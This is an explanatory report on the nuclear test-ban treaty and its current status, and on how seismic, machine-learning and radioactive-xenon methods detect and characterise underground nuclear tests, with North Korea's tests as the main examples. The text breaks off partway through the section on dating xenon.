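# Detecting nuclear weapons tests, and what a test ban can verify when weapons are designed by simulation

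## What does a nuclear test ban forbid, and where does it stand?

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn whether a nuclear device works, how much energy it releases, or what its blast and radiation do to things nearby. A test ban is an agreement not to carry out such tests. Governments have concluded several since 1963. The broadest, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT), bans nuclear explosions of every size, everywhere. It has 188 signatories but has never entered into force. Nearly all testing still stopped around the time it opened for signature, because the main nuclear powers each promised to stop. Those promises are now under more strain than they have been for decades.

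### The words in the ban

A nuclear explosion starts with a chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium or plutonium, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. If each split leads on average to less than one further split, the material is subcritical and the reaction dies away. If it leads to exactly one, the material is critical and the reaction runs at a steady rate, as in a power station. If it leads to more than one, the material is supercritical and the reaction grows, in a weapon fast enough to cause an explosion. Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fusing light nuclei, but they too begin with a chain reaction.

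An explosion's yield is the energy it releases, stated as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. It is measured in tonnes or kilotons (thousands of tonnes). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

Article I of the 1996 treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids each party to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The words "any other nuclear explosion" extend the ban to "peaceful" blasts. The United States and the Soviet Union had both used these for civil engineering, and signed a separate treaty in 1976 to regulate them. Each party must also prevent nuclear explosions in any place under its control, and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's.

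Article I contains no figure for yield. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026), the arms control specialist Lynn Rusten writes that the negotiators agreed to forbid any test that produces "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". Diplomats call this the zero-yield reading, under which no such test is allowed, however small its yield. In October 2026 remarks published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said that the five nuclear-armed members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) all understand the ban this way, though the United States has accused Russia of very small tests that would break it.

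Much weapons work therefore stays legal. A state may fly its missiles, take old warheads apart to look for decay, and simulate detonations on computers. It may also carry out subcritical experiments, which drive nuclear material with chemical explosives but never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty does not restrict the possession of nuclear weapons. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, gives the treaty's aims as constraining the qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons and ending the development of new types. A ban on explosions can slow that work only as far as designers need explosive tests.

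### Two thousand explosions

For half a century they behaved as if they did. The usual source for test counts is *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that researches arms control and lobbies for it. The Association last reviewed the tally in October 2025, and no state has announced a test since.

| State | In the atmosphere | Underground | Total | First test | Last test | Position on the 1996 treaty |
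|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 | 1,030 | July 1945 | September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 219 | 496 | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 | Ratified 2000, withdrew ratification 2023 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 210 | February 1960 | January 1996 | Ratified 1998 |
| Britain | 21 | 24 | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 | Ratified 1998 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 45 | October 1964 | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
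| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 6 | October 2006 | September 2017 | Not signed |
| India | 0 | 3 | 3 | May 1974 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 2 | May 1998 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| All | 528 | 1,528 | 2,056 | | | |

Test totals vary slightly with the counting rules. The Association treats simultaneous explosions as one test, so the five devices that Pakistan says it fired on 28 May 1998 count once. It counts 24 joint American and British tests as British, whereas the US Department of Energy now counts them as American, for a US total of 1,054. The Association also leaves out the "Vela incident" of 1979, a flash that an American satellite recorded over the southern seas. No government has officially called the flash a nuclear explosion, but the Association thinks the evidence is strong and suspects an Israeli test with South African help.

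According to the Association, the overwhelming majority of the tests served "weapons development" or "weapons effects". In development tests, designers fired a new warhead design, compared the result with their prediction, and changed the design. Effects tests exposed equipment to a nuclear blast to find out what would survive. Some tests were proof tests, in which a finished design was fired to confirm that it worked.

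Each explosion also produced measurements, and a state that kept them has a test archive against which it can check its computer models. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 85 per cent of all tests, so their archives are by far the largest. China has 45 tests to draw on, against more than a thousand for the United States. Rusten concludes that Washington and Moscow would lose most if testing began again and that China would arguably gain most, because the states with the fewest results have the most left to learn. This is a good argument, and it contradicts the common intuition that a state falls behind by not testing. It does assume that old measurements keep their value as warheads age and designs change.

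### From the atmosphere to a complete ban

Testing peaked in 1962 with 178 explosions, many of them in the open air. Arms control arguments had not produced a ban, but public alarm over radioactive fallout led the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to agree to the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in the oceans and in space. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

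Underground testing remained legal, so the programmes moved underground. About seven in ten of the tests in the Association's list took place after 1963. The treaty worked well as a public health measure but did very little to slow weapons development.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1974, prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not limit the number of tests or their purpose, and it did not enter into force until 1990. Monitoring it was a narrower job than monitoring a full ban. As the National Research Council explained in *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), explosions near the limit sent detectable signals over the whole surface of the Earth, so they were easy to find, but their size was hard to estimate accurately. Under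 a ban on all explosions, the events that matter most are the small ones, which are hard to find and easy to confuse with earthquakes and quarry blasts.

Moscow declared a moratorium on testing in 1991, and Washington followed in 1992. Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994, in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. France and China kept testing during the talks, and China's last test came on 29 July 1996. The negotiations ended without agreement on 9 August, with India opposed to the text. The treaty's supporters then took the draft to the United Nations General Assembly, which needs only a majority, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a retrospective by the international physicians' movement against nuclear war, describes this route as unusual for a disarmament treaty. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September,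 and 71 states signed that day. President Clinton used the pen with which Kennedy had signed the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

### Why the treaty is not in force

The treaty was adopted despite India's objection, but it will not enter into force until 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, by Reaching Critical Will, explains that the negotiators chose members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. The aim was to include every state that could plausibly build a bomb, but the requirement also gave each of the 44 a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

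Nine of them have not ratified the treaty or no longer count as having done so. A July 2026 fact sheet lists them as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (CTBTO, 2026). India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and no president has sent it back for another vote.

Outside this group, the treaty is close to universal. Tonga signed and ratified it on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. This brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, and completed ratification in the Pacific, where three nuclear powers used to test. It did not bring entry into force closer, because Tonga is not among the 44.

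In November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification that Russia, one of the 44 Annex 2 states, had made in 2000. Russian officials said the aim was to match the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia remains a signatory and said it would continue to refrain from tests as long as the United States did. The treaty's supporters could do little in response. In their 2025 declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they regretted the withdrawal by "one Annex 2 State" without naming Russia.

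Because the treaty is not in force, the CTBTO is formally still a preparatory commission. It has nearly 300 staff, a budget of about 130 million dollars a year, and a global sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), with more than nine-tenths of its 337 planned facilities already running. But the treaty's strongest tool is on-site inspection, and no one has the right to inspect the site of a suspicious event until the treaty enters into force, so a doubtful signal can remain unresolved.

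### What holds in the meantime

Without a treaty in force, individual governments have declared moratoria, which are statements that they will not test. The five established nuclear powers have each had one since 1996 at the latest, and India and Pakistan each declared one after their 1998 tests.

Breaking a moratorium carries no legal penalty, and it has happened before. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused testing in late 1958 without a treaty. *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists no tests for 1959 and only three, all French, for 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and fired 59 devices by the end of the year. The United States followed, and 1962 set the record for tests in a single year. The present pause has lasted far longer and is backed by a monitoring network, but Rusten notes that the United States, Russia and China each keep a programme that would let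 them resume testing.

A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it is legally obliged not to act against the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not mean to join. Rusten counts China, Russia and the United States as bound by this rule. The CTBTO's own account, *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026), more cautiously describes the ban as relying on voluntary compliance. Both descriptions are defensible, because the signatories have a legal duty but no court or inspectorate enforces it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty, so they do not have this duty.

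On 29 October 2025, Washington time, President Trump put the American moratorium in question. He wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had instructed the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis", and that this would begin immediately. It was unclear what he meant. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but these were tests of delivery systems and involved no nuclear explosion. Lewis and Stein (2025), in the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for explosive tests of warheads. The Pentagon routinely tests missiles. Later statements by Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth, who spoke of "resuming testing",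 did not clarify what Trump meant.

Within days the Energy Secretary said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. This is the most specific official statement so far, and the Energy Department would have to carry out the tests. Rusten nonetheless judged in February 2026 that the administration had not settled the question. Putin had meanwhile ordered his officials to draw up options for resuming tests, but said that Russia would test only if the United States did. China restated its own moratorium. In autumn 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution in support of the treaty, which passed 168 to one with three abstentions. Washington explained that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification".

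The argument for testing "on an equal basis" depends on others having tested. In February 2026 American officials specifically alleged that China had carried out a small concealed explosion in June 2020. China denies it, and Kimball said in October 2026 that nobody had independently confirmed it. At the end of August the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the General Assembly that even contemplating a return to testing was dangerous, as Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). In September North Korea, the only state that has openly tested in this century, rejected an international call to stop, calling it a "grave political provocation", according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026).

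Even so, it has not tested either. The last confirmed nuclear test anywhere was North Korea's on 3 September 2017. On 14 January 2026 the gap since then became the longest since 1945, overtaking the eight years and four months between Pakistan's last test and North Korea's first, and by December 2026 it had passed nine years. The CTBTO claims only that no test has been "declared or detected" in that time, and detection depends on the quality of the instruments. The American government is among those trying to improve them. On 30 September 2026 it set off a large chemical explosion under the Nevada desert, at the site of most of its old nuclear tests. The purpose was to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency that looks after American warheads.

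## How do seismologists recognise an underground nuclear explosion?

The Nevada explosion took place underground, and so has every known nuclear test since China's last atmospheric one in 1980, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Rock blocks the flash and can keep in the radioactive debris, but it carries vibrations for thousands of kilometres. Seismometers, which record the movement of the ground, are therefore the main tool for detecting underground tests. They also pick up earthquakes and mine blasts. Each year there are about 60,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, and mines use several million tonnes of chemical explosives. Seismologists have to find a possible test among these signals, locate it, estimate its size, and then decide what it was. North Korea's test of 3 September 2017, the largest anywhere this century, illustrates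 each step.

### From the explosion to the seismometer

North Korea fired the device at 03:30 universal time beneath Mount Mantap. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, producing compressional waves, or P waves, in which the rock moves back and forth along the line of travel, as air does in a sound wave. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, producing strong shear waves, or S waves, in which the rock moves from side to side. S waves travel at about 60 per cent of the speed of P waves, and the delay between their arrivals gives a rough distance to the source. Both earthquakes and explosions also produce surface waves, which travel along the ground.

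The P waves went down into the Earth's interior and came up again on other continents. After 11 minutes they reached the instruments of NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation, 7,360 km away, according to its *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017). Between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from the source, P waves lose little strength with distance, so stations outside a large country can monitor its interior. Most monitoring before the 1990s worked this way.

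Stations within about 1,600 km of the source record stronger signals with higher frequencies than distant stations do. These regional waves are harder to interpret because they travel through the crust and the top of the mantle, where the rock varies a lot from place to place. But for explosions below a kiloton, the signal at distant stations is often too weak to use, so seismologists have to rely on the regional one. After the Soviet Union broke up, archives of regional recordings from Central Asia became available. The National Academy of Sciences (2002), in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, reports that seismologists used these recordings to find 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan that distant stations had not revealed, most of them below a kiloton.

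### Picking the signal out of the noise

Wind, surf, traffic and small earthquakes keep every seismometer moving, and this background noise can be stronger than a weak signal. Kitov (2026), in *Seismic noise suppression*, notes that much of the noise consists of real seismic waves from other sources, so it can closely resemble the signal. The simplest remedy is to filter the record, keeping only the frequencies at which the signal is stronger than the noise.

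A better remedy is to use many sensors. An array is a group of seismometers, typically 5 to 30 spread over several square kilometres, that record together. A P wave from a given direction reaches some sensors slightly before others. A computer shifts the records to remove these delays and adds them up, so the wave adds in full while the noise, which is mostly out of step, partly cancels. Seismologists call this beamforming. If the noise is random, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by the square root of the number of sensors, so 25 sensors give a fivefold improvement. Kitov reports that arrays can lower the detection threshold by a factor of five (about 0.7 of a magnitude unit) or more. The real gain is smaller when neighbouring sensors share some of the same noise, or when the wave crosses the array differently than the calculation assumes. Arrays also show which direction a wave came from,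 because only the right set of delays brings the records into step. The CTBTO's network, the IMS, has more than 30 arrays, the smallest about 200 metres across and the largest 42 km.

The standard detector keeps two running averages of the size of the ground movement, one over a short moment and one over a longer stretch such as a minute. It flags the arrival of a seismic wave when the short average exceeds the long one by a set factor. Kitov uses a factor of four. A lower factor would catch weaker waves but also flag more noise. The automatic system easily detected North Korea's nuclear test in September 2017, with 36 seismic stations contributing to the first detection, according to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).

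### From arrivals to a located event

A network this sensitive detects tens of thousands of wave arrivals a day, and people or software must work out which ones came from the same event. Seismologists call this task association. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences described it as the hardest software problem at the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna. Waves from different events overlap at each station, and the centre's prototype left at least 40 per cent of a day's detections unmatched. Most of these came from events too small for three stations to record.

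Seismologists usually need at least three stations to locate an event usefully. Software guesses the event's place, depth and time, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the guess until the calculated arrival times match the observed ones as closely as possible. Some error remains because the arrival times of weak signals are uncertain, and so is the speed of the waves through particular rocks. Seismologists reduce the uncertainty in wave speed by studying past events whose positions they know well and correcting later calculations for the same area. The result is an ellipse on the map that should contain the event with a stated probability, usually 90 per cent. The monitoring community aims for ellipses of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, because that is the largest area the treaty would let inspectors search.

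Member states received the 2017 data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later, with better versions within four and six hours. After the automatic analysis, human analysts at the data centre review the list of events under strict rules on how many good arrivals an event must have. They correct the times, add stations the software did not use, and publish the result as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The bulletin of 5 September drew on 41 primary stations, which send data to Vienna continuously, and 90 auxiliary stations, which send it on request. It put the explosion inside an ellipse of 109 square kilometres at the known test site. The CTBTO has enlarged the network a little since then, and at the end of 2025 it had certified 45 of the 50 planned primary stations and 110 of the 120 auxiliary ones.

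### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists measure the size of an event by its body-wave magnitude, written mb. They take the height of the P wave at each station, correct it for distance and depth, and average the results on a logarithmic scale, so one unit more means ground movement ten times as large. The first automatic estimate for the 2017 test was 5.8, and analysts raised it to 6.1.

Turning magnitude into yield requires past explosions whose yield is known. For a well-coupled explosion in hard rock, meaning one in close contact with the rock around it, both American academies' reports give the same relation:

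mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

Here Y is the yield in kilotons. The relation comes from Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, and the National Research Council also applies it to Lop Nur in China. It gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for 150 kilotons, the limit in the 1974 treaty, and about 4.2 for 500 tonnes (Y = 0.5). One unit of magnitude corresponds to a factor of about 20 in yield, so the analysts' correction from 5.8 to 6.1 in 2017 multiplied the implied yield by 2.5.

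The factor is 20 rather than 10 because states bury larger devices deeper to contain them, and a deeper explosion turns less of its energy into seismic waves. For explosions at a fixed depth, the 0.75 becomes 1. Both reports prefer that steeper relation for very small events, since a tester is unlikely to bury a tiny device as deep as the first formula implies. By the National Academy of Sciences' figures, a magnitude of 3.0 corresponds to 12 tonnes under the first relation and 40 tonnes under the fixed-depth one. The yield quoted for a very small event therefore depends heavily on the assumed burial depth.

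The other constant, 4.45, depends mainly on where the test takes place. Kazakhstan sits on old, stable rock that transmits P waves efficiently. The mantle under Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of them, so the same explosion produces a weaker signal at distant stations, and the constant for Nevada is 4.05. For the Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, it is 4.30. The type of rock around the device also affects the constant, though only slightly among hard rocks.

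In 1982 the United States tested a device named Atrisco in Nevada, with an announced yield of 138 kilotons. Its magnitude was 5.7, close to the 5.65 that the Nevada relation predicts. The Kazakh relation would give only 46 kilotons for the same magnitude. The opposite mistake had political consequences. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan would have had a magnitude of about 6.1, and somebody who applied the Nevada relation would have estimated about 500 kilotons and accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. The two governments argued over the right relation for years and settled the matter through close technical cooperation at each other's test sites.

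### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea's tests are the best modern record of how the monitoring system performs. The Arms Control Association lists the CTBTO's results for the first three tests, and the CTBTO's pages *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) and *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) cover the next two. *Discrimination of Seismic Events (2006 to 2020) in North Korea* (Tibi, 2021) lists the magnitudes from the US National Earthquake Information Center.

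| Test | Magnitude, CTBTO | Magnitude, US | Seismic stations that recorded it | Location ellipse (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 22 | 880 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 61 | 265 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 94 | 181 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 5.1 | 77 | 214 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 5.3 | over 100 | not stated |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 131 | 109 |

The ellipse shrank to an eighth of its first size. The network, only about 60 per cent complete in 2006, had grown, but so had the explosions. The January 2016 test was nearly the same size as the 2013 test and its ellipse was no smaller, which suggests that much of the improvement came from North Korea's larger devices. The Arms Control Association concludes from the first three tests that no state could be confident of testing in secret. The record supports this for explosions of magnitude 4.1 or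 more at a known site, but it is weaker evidence about smaller explosions elsewhere.

The two magnitude columns differ by about 0.2 because the agencies measure differently, and this has a large effect on the estimated yield. The National Research Council groups North Korea with Kazakhstan and Lop Nur as places where seismic waves travel efficiently, so the relation above should apply. For the last test, it gives about 160 kilotons from the CTBTO's magnitude of 6.1 and about 290 from the American 6.3. NORSAR, which also measured 6.1, estimated 250. Seismologists can therefore disagree about a test's yield by a factor of nearly two even when they can locate it to within a few kilometres.

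### Explosion or earthquake?

Seismologists then work out whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake, a step they call discrimination. The location is often enough to tell. About 70 per cent of earthquakes occur under the ocean, where an explosion in the water would make a very loud sound, so a seabed event without that sound is an earthquake. Analysts look closely at any signal from an area where earthquakes are almost unknown, and where earthquakes are common they have many earlier ones to compare it with.

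Depth rules out many more events. An event 50 km down cannot be a test, and the data centre screens out any event that is, with high confidence, deeper than 10 km. The best evidence for depth is a set of waves that travel up from the source, reflect off the surface above it, and arrive at the station after the direct P wave. The deeper the source, the longer the delay.

For shallow events on land, analysts compare the size of the surface waves with that of the P waves. An earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times as large as those of an explosion with equally strong P waves. This comparison worked well for decades, but it usually fails much below magnitude 4, because the surface waves of small events are lost in the noise. It also worked less well on the North Korean tests, even though all of them were above magnitude 4.

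Seismologists instead use the ratio of P waves to S waves at regional stations. *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (Walter, Dodge and colleagues, 2018) compares one South Korean station's records of North Korea's 2017 test and a magnitude 5.4 earthquake that struck South Korea that November. The records show very strong S waves from the earthquake but almost no distinct S wave from the explosion, which was larger. At a station in north-east China, the ratio separates all six North Korean tests from the region's earthquakes, provided that seismologists use frequencies above about two cycles per second.

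Nobody fully understands why the frequency matters. A perfectly spherical explosion in uniform rock would make no S waves, yet real explosions make some, and Walter and colleagues describe the mechanism as an open problem. Chemical explosions fired in Nevada since the early 2010s, and recorded by dense sets of instruments, suggest that the high-frequency S waves in hard rock come from movement along existing cracks, while the low-frequency ones come from P and surface waves that scatter off nearby irregularities. The ratio also fails to distinguish a handful of old Soviet tests from earthquakes. The method has a good empirical record, but because the theory is incomplete, it is most reliable where seismologists have already recorded both explosions and earthquakes.

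Tibi, a seismologist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, measured how well the ratio separates explosions from earthquakes in North Korea. The study used 13 regional stations and two versions of the ratio, based on P waves that had taken different paths. It fitted a statistical rule to the first five tests and to five of the small earthquakes that followed the 2017 test. The rule correctly classified all six tests, including the sixth, which was not used to fit it, and all 13 earthquakes. It also classified as earthquakes two events in the south of the country, in 2019 and 2020, that had caught the monitors' attention. The estimated error rates are at least 1.8 and 5.2 per cent for the two ratios separately, and below one in a hundred billion for both together. The combined figure is a theoretical minimum that assumes bell-shaped distributions, and five examples of each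 kind are too few to test that assumption for such rare errors. Tibi concludes only that the rule should work for "similarly executed" explosions in North Korea.

The ratio of P to S waves can mislead if analysts use it alone. Eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test, a second event occurred at almost the same place, two magnitude units smaller. By that ratio it looks like an earthquake, and Tibi could not clearly separate it from the earthquakes. Walter and colleagues added a second comparison, between the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the S waves. The second event had unusually little high-frequency energy, like the collapse after the Atrisco test, which distinguished it from both earthquakes and explosions. In Nevada, the roof of the cavity left by a nuclear explosion often fell in, and by April 2018 the CTBTO also thought a collapse was the likely cause of the second event.

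None of these methods can show that an explosion was nuclear. Mine blasts are usually recognisable because operators fire many small charges in sequence, but a single buried chemical charge makes the same seismic waves as a small nuclear one. In 2017 the CTBTO called the event "consistent with a man-made explosion" and said that only radioactivity could prove it nuclear. The data centre supplies the measurements and screens out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgement to its member states.

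A less obvious case is the magnitude 4.8 event that stations recorded close to China's Lop Nur test site on 27 February 2022. If it had been a well-coupled explosion, the relation above would give a yield of about 3 kilotons. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, located it jointly with past nuclear tests whose positions they knew well, and placed it about 25 km north-west of the test tunnels. They reconstructed the forces at the source from regional records and found mostly slip on a fault, with one block pushed up over the other, at a depth of 20 to 25 km. Reflected waves on records from Alaska agreed with that depth, and the waveforms looked more like those of earlier local earthquakes than those of old Chinese tests. All these findings point to an earthquake, and the depth alone is nearly conclusive. The June 2020 event that the United States calls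 a concealed test was much weaker and left seismologists far less evidence.

### Looking for a known shape

The standard detector reacts to any rise in ground movement. Template matching is more selective. Two events of the same kind at nearly the same place send their waves through the same rock to the same station, so the two records have nearly the same shape, even if one event is a thousand times weaker. A seismologist can therefore take the record of a known event as a template, slide it along the continuous record from the same station, and calculate at each position how well the two match:

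cc = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

The x values are the template, a recording of a known event, and the y values are a stretch of record of equal length. The correlation coefficient, cc, is 1 when the two shapes are identical, even if their amplitudes differ, and near 0 when they are unrelated. A spike in cc marks a probable repeat of the known event. On an array, the computer calculates cc for each sensor and adds the results.

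Kitov compared template matching with ordinary beamforming by adding more and more artificial random noise to an array station's record of a large earthquake in March 2022. Beamforming stopped detecting the earthquake once the added noise was about as large as the signal's peak, while template matching still detected it until the noise was about ten times as large. A little random noise raised the template detector's signal-to-noise ratio from about 42 to 55, because it broke up the part of the natural background that happened to resemble the template. In a few trials at the data centre, analysts who started from a list of events found by template matching ended up with 50 to 100 per cent more events that met the bulletin's rules than the official bulletin contained.

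North Korea's tests show the uses and limits of template matching. Kitov and Rozhkov (2018), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, studied 13 aftershocks of the last two tests. Routine processing had detected two of them. Template matching found three more with the explosions as templates and another with known aftershocks as templates. CTBTO analysts also used template matching to place the 2017 collapse at about the same spot as the explosion. Walter and colleagues used several small events from the autumn of 2017 as templates and found similar events from before the test, in 2014 and perhaps as early as 2011. They concluded that the autumn events should not be called aftershocks, and these may be ordinary earthquakes a few kilometres north of the site.

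The method needs a template, so it works best at old test sites and poorly where nothing has been recorded before. Kitov reports that synthetic templates, which a computer calculates from a model, detect events almost as well as recorded ones, which would ease this restriction. A match shows only that two events were close together and produced similar waves. An explosion's record can also match an aftershock, so analysts still have to work out what kind of event they have found.

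### What machine learning has added

Machine learning has so far made the most difference to picking, which is marking the exact moment when a P or S wave arrives. Analysts do this well, but there are few of them, and *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) notes that the growing number of recording channels has made picking by hand ever more expensive. PhaseNet, the most widely tested of the new pickers, is a neural network trained on analysts' picks. It takes a seismic record and estimates, for each moment, the probability that a P or an S wave is arriving. Such networks usually work less well on records unlike those they were trained on. Most public training data come from local earthquakes, whereas a test-ban monitor needs to pick faint waves from far away.

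Steinberg and Gaebler (2025), in *Deep learning based phase picking on seismological IMS stations*, retrained the neural network PhaseNet at Germany's federal geoscience institute on 2.55 million arrival picks from the monitoring system's own bulletin, leaving out the North Korean tests. On later events it had not seen, the retrained version did better than the original and two other published versions. On a distant record of the 2017 test, both the original and the retrained version detected the explosion, but only the retrained one detected the collapse eight minutes later. It also marked several false arrivals. After retraining, a second network, EQTransformer, produced false detections on an Antarctic earthquake that its original version had handled correctly.

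False alarms are a particular burden for a monitoring centre because a person has to look at each one. Heck, Garcia and Tibi, at Sandia, trained PhaseNet on data from the monitoring network and compared it with models trained on eight other datasets. All the models found a similar share of the real arrivals, but those trained on the monitoring network's own data produced a tenth as many false ones.

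These pickers treat each station as a single sensor and so lose the advantage of arrays. In a 2026 study, which the geoscience magazine Eos reported in July, Köhler and colleagues used 30 years of array data from NORSAR and others to compare three ways of restoring it. The most accurate was to combine the sensors' signals by the classic method first and train the network on the result. Training the network to combine the signals itself was somewhat less accurate but needed the least computing, and the researchers recommend it for real-time monitoring. Outside the regions in its training data, the network still recognised P waves well but S waves badly. This weakness matters because the best test for telling explosions from earthquakes depends on S waves. The training data came from a limited region, and worldwide data should help.

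Other groups want networks to help sort events as well. *Differential Seismic Phase Detection Probability as a Potential Attribute for Discrimination*, presented to American seismologists in 2025, proposes that when a picker assigns a high probability to the P wave and a low one to the S wave, the difference is a hint of an explosion. The proposal covers single buried charges and small earthquakes within 300 km of the stations. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination in the Pacific Northwest*, Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025) used models to separate earthquakes, explosions, surface events and noise, a more realistic task than the two-way classification in most earlier work.

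The data centre already uses statistical learning daily in the association step. A program called NET-VISA looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections across the network, using a physical model of how waves travel and what it has learned about each station. The centre now adds the events NET-VISA finds to its automatic lists, according to Shashkin (2025), who works on the system at the CTBTO. The program retrains every week on three months of data. Because experts worried that a training error could disrupt operations, Shashkin and colleagues have tested a version that learns from ten years of data at once. Analysts still check the events before they enter the reviewed bulletin.

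## What do radioactive gas, sound and satellites add?

A buried chemical charge makes the same seismic waves as a nuclear one. This hardly matters for the largest events, since nobody could carry a hundred thousand tonnes of chemical explosive into a North Korean mountain unnoticed. But for events of a kiloton or less, monitors need the radioactive products of a chain reaction to tell whether the explosion was nuclear. Seismometers also work poorly for explosions in the air. The IMS therefore includes three other networks, which measure radioactivity, sound in the sea and very low-frequency sound in the air. A few states also use their own aircraft and satellites.

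### Which gases escape

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, the fragments are radioactive isotopes of many elements. After an explosion in the open air, most stick to dust and drift with the wind. *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015) gives barium-140 and caesium-137 as typical examples. After an underground explosion, the rock traps most of the fragments, but xenon is a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can travel up through cracks. Some may escape within hours, and the rest can seep out over weeks or months as changes in air pressure draw gas out of the ground. The National Research Council judged in 2012 that at least half of underground tests of about a kiloton or more, even those by experienced testers, may promptly release enough xenon for distant stations to detect.

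Four xenon isotopes are useful for monitoring: xenon-131m, xenon-133, xenon-133m and xenon-135. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an underground nuclear explosion strike calcium in the rock, is another good sign of a test, but the treaty's planners reserve it for on-site inspections.

Every radionuclide station draws air through a filter, and a detector measures the gamma rays from the trapped dust. Some stations also have a noble gas system, which separates xenon from the air and counts its radioactive decays. These systems can detect radioactive xenon at 0.1 to 0.2 thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre of air, which is roughly one decay every two hours in each cubic metre. Xenon monitoring was so new when governments negotiated the treaty that they specified it for only 40 of the 80 stations. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 73 of the 80 stations but only 26 of the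 40 xenon systems, with six more installed.

The CTBTO has calculated how likely the finished network would be to detect a one-kiloton explosion within 14 days. The global average is about 97 per cent for an explosion in the atmosphere and about 88 per cent for one underground. The underground figure assumes that a tenth of the xenon escapes at once. When the rock holds the gas in, the number of stations makes little difference.

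### Dating the gas and tracing it back

The isotopes decay at different speeds, so their proportions show roughly how old the gas is. Half of any amount of xenon-133 decays in about 5 days, and half of any xenon-131m in 11.9 days. If nothing adds to either isotope, the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m after t days is

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(−t/8.6)

where R₀ is the ratio at the start and 8.6 days comes from 1/(1/5 − 1/11.9). The ratio halves every 8.6 days, so after eight weeks it has fallen by a factor of about 90. The real calculation is harder, because radioactive iodine from the explosion keeps decaying into xenon, and analysts do not know when the gas separated from the iodine.

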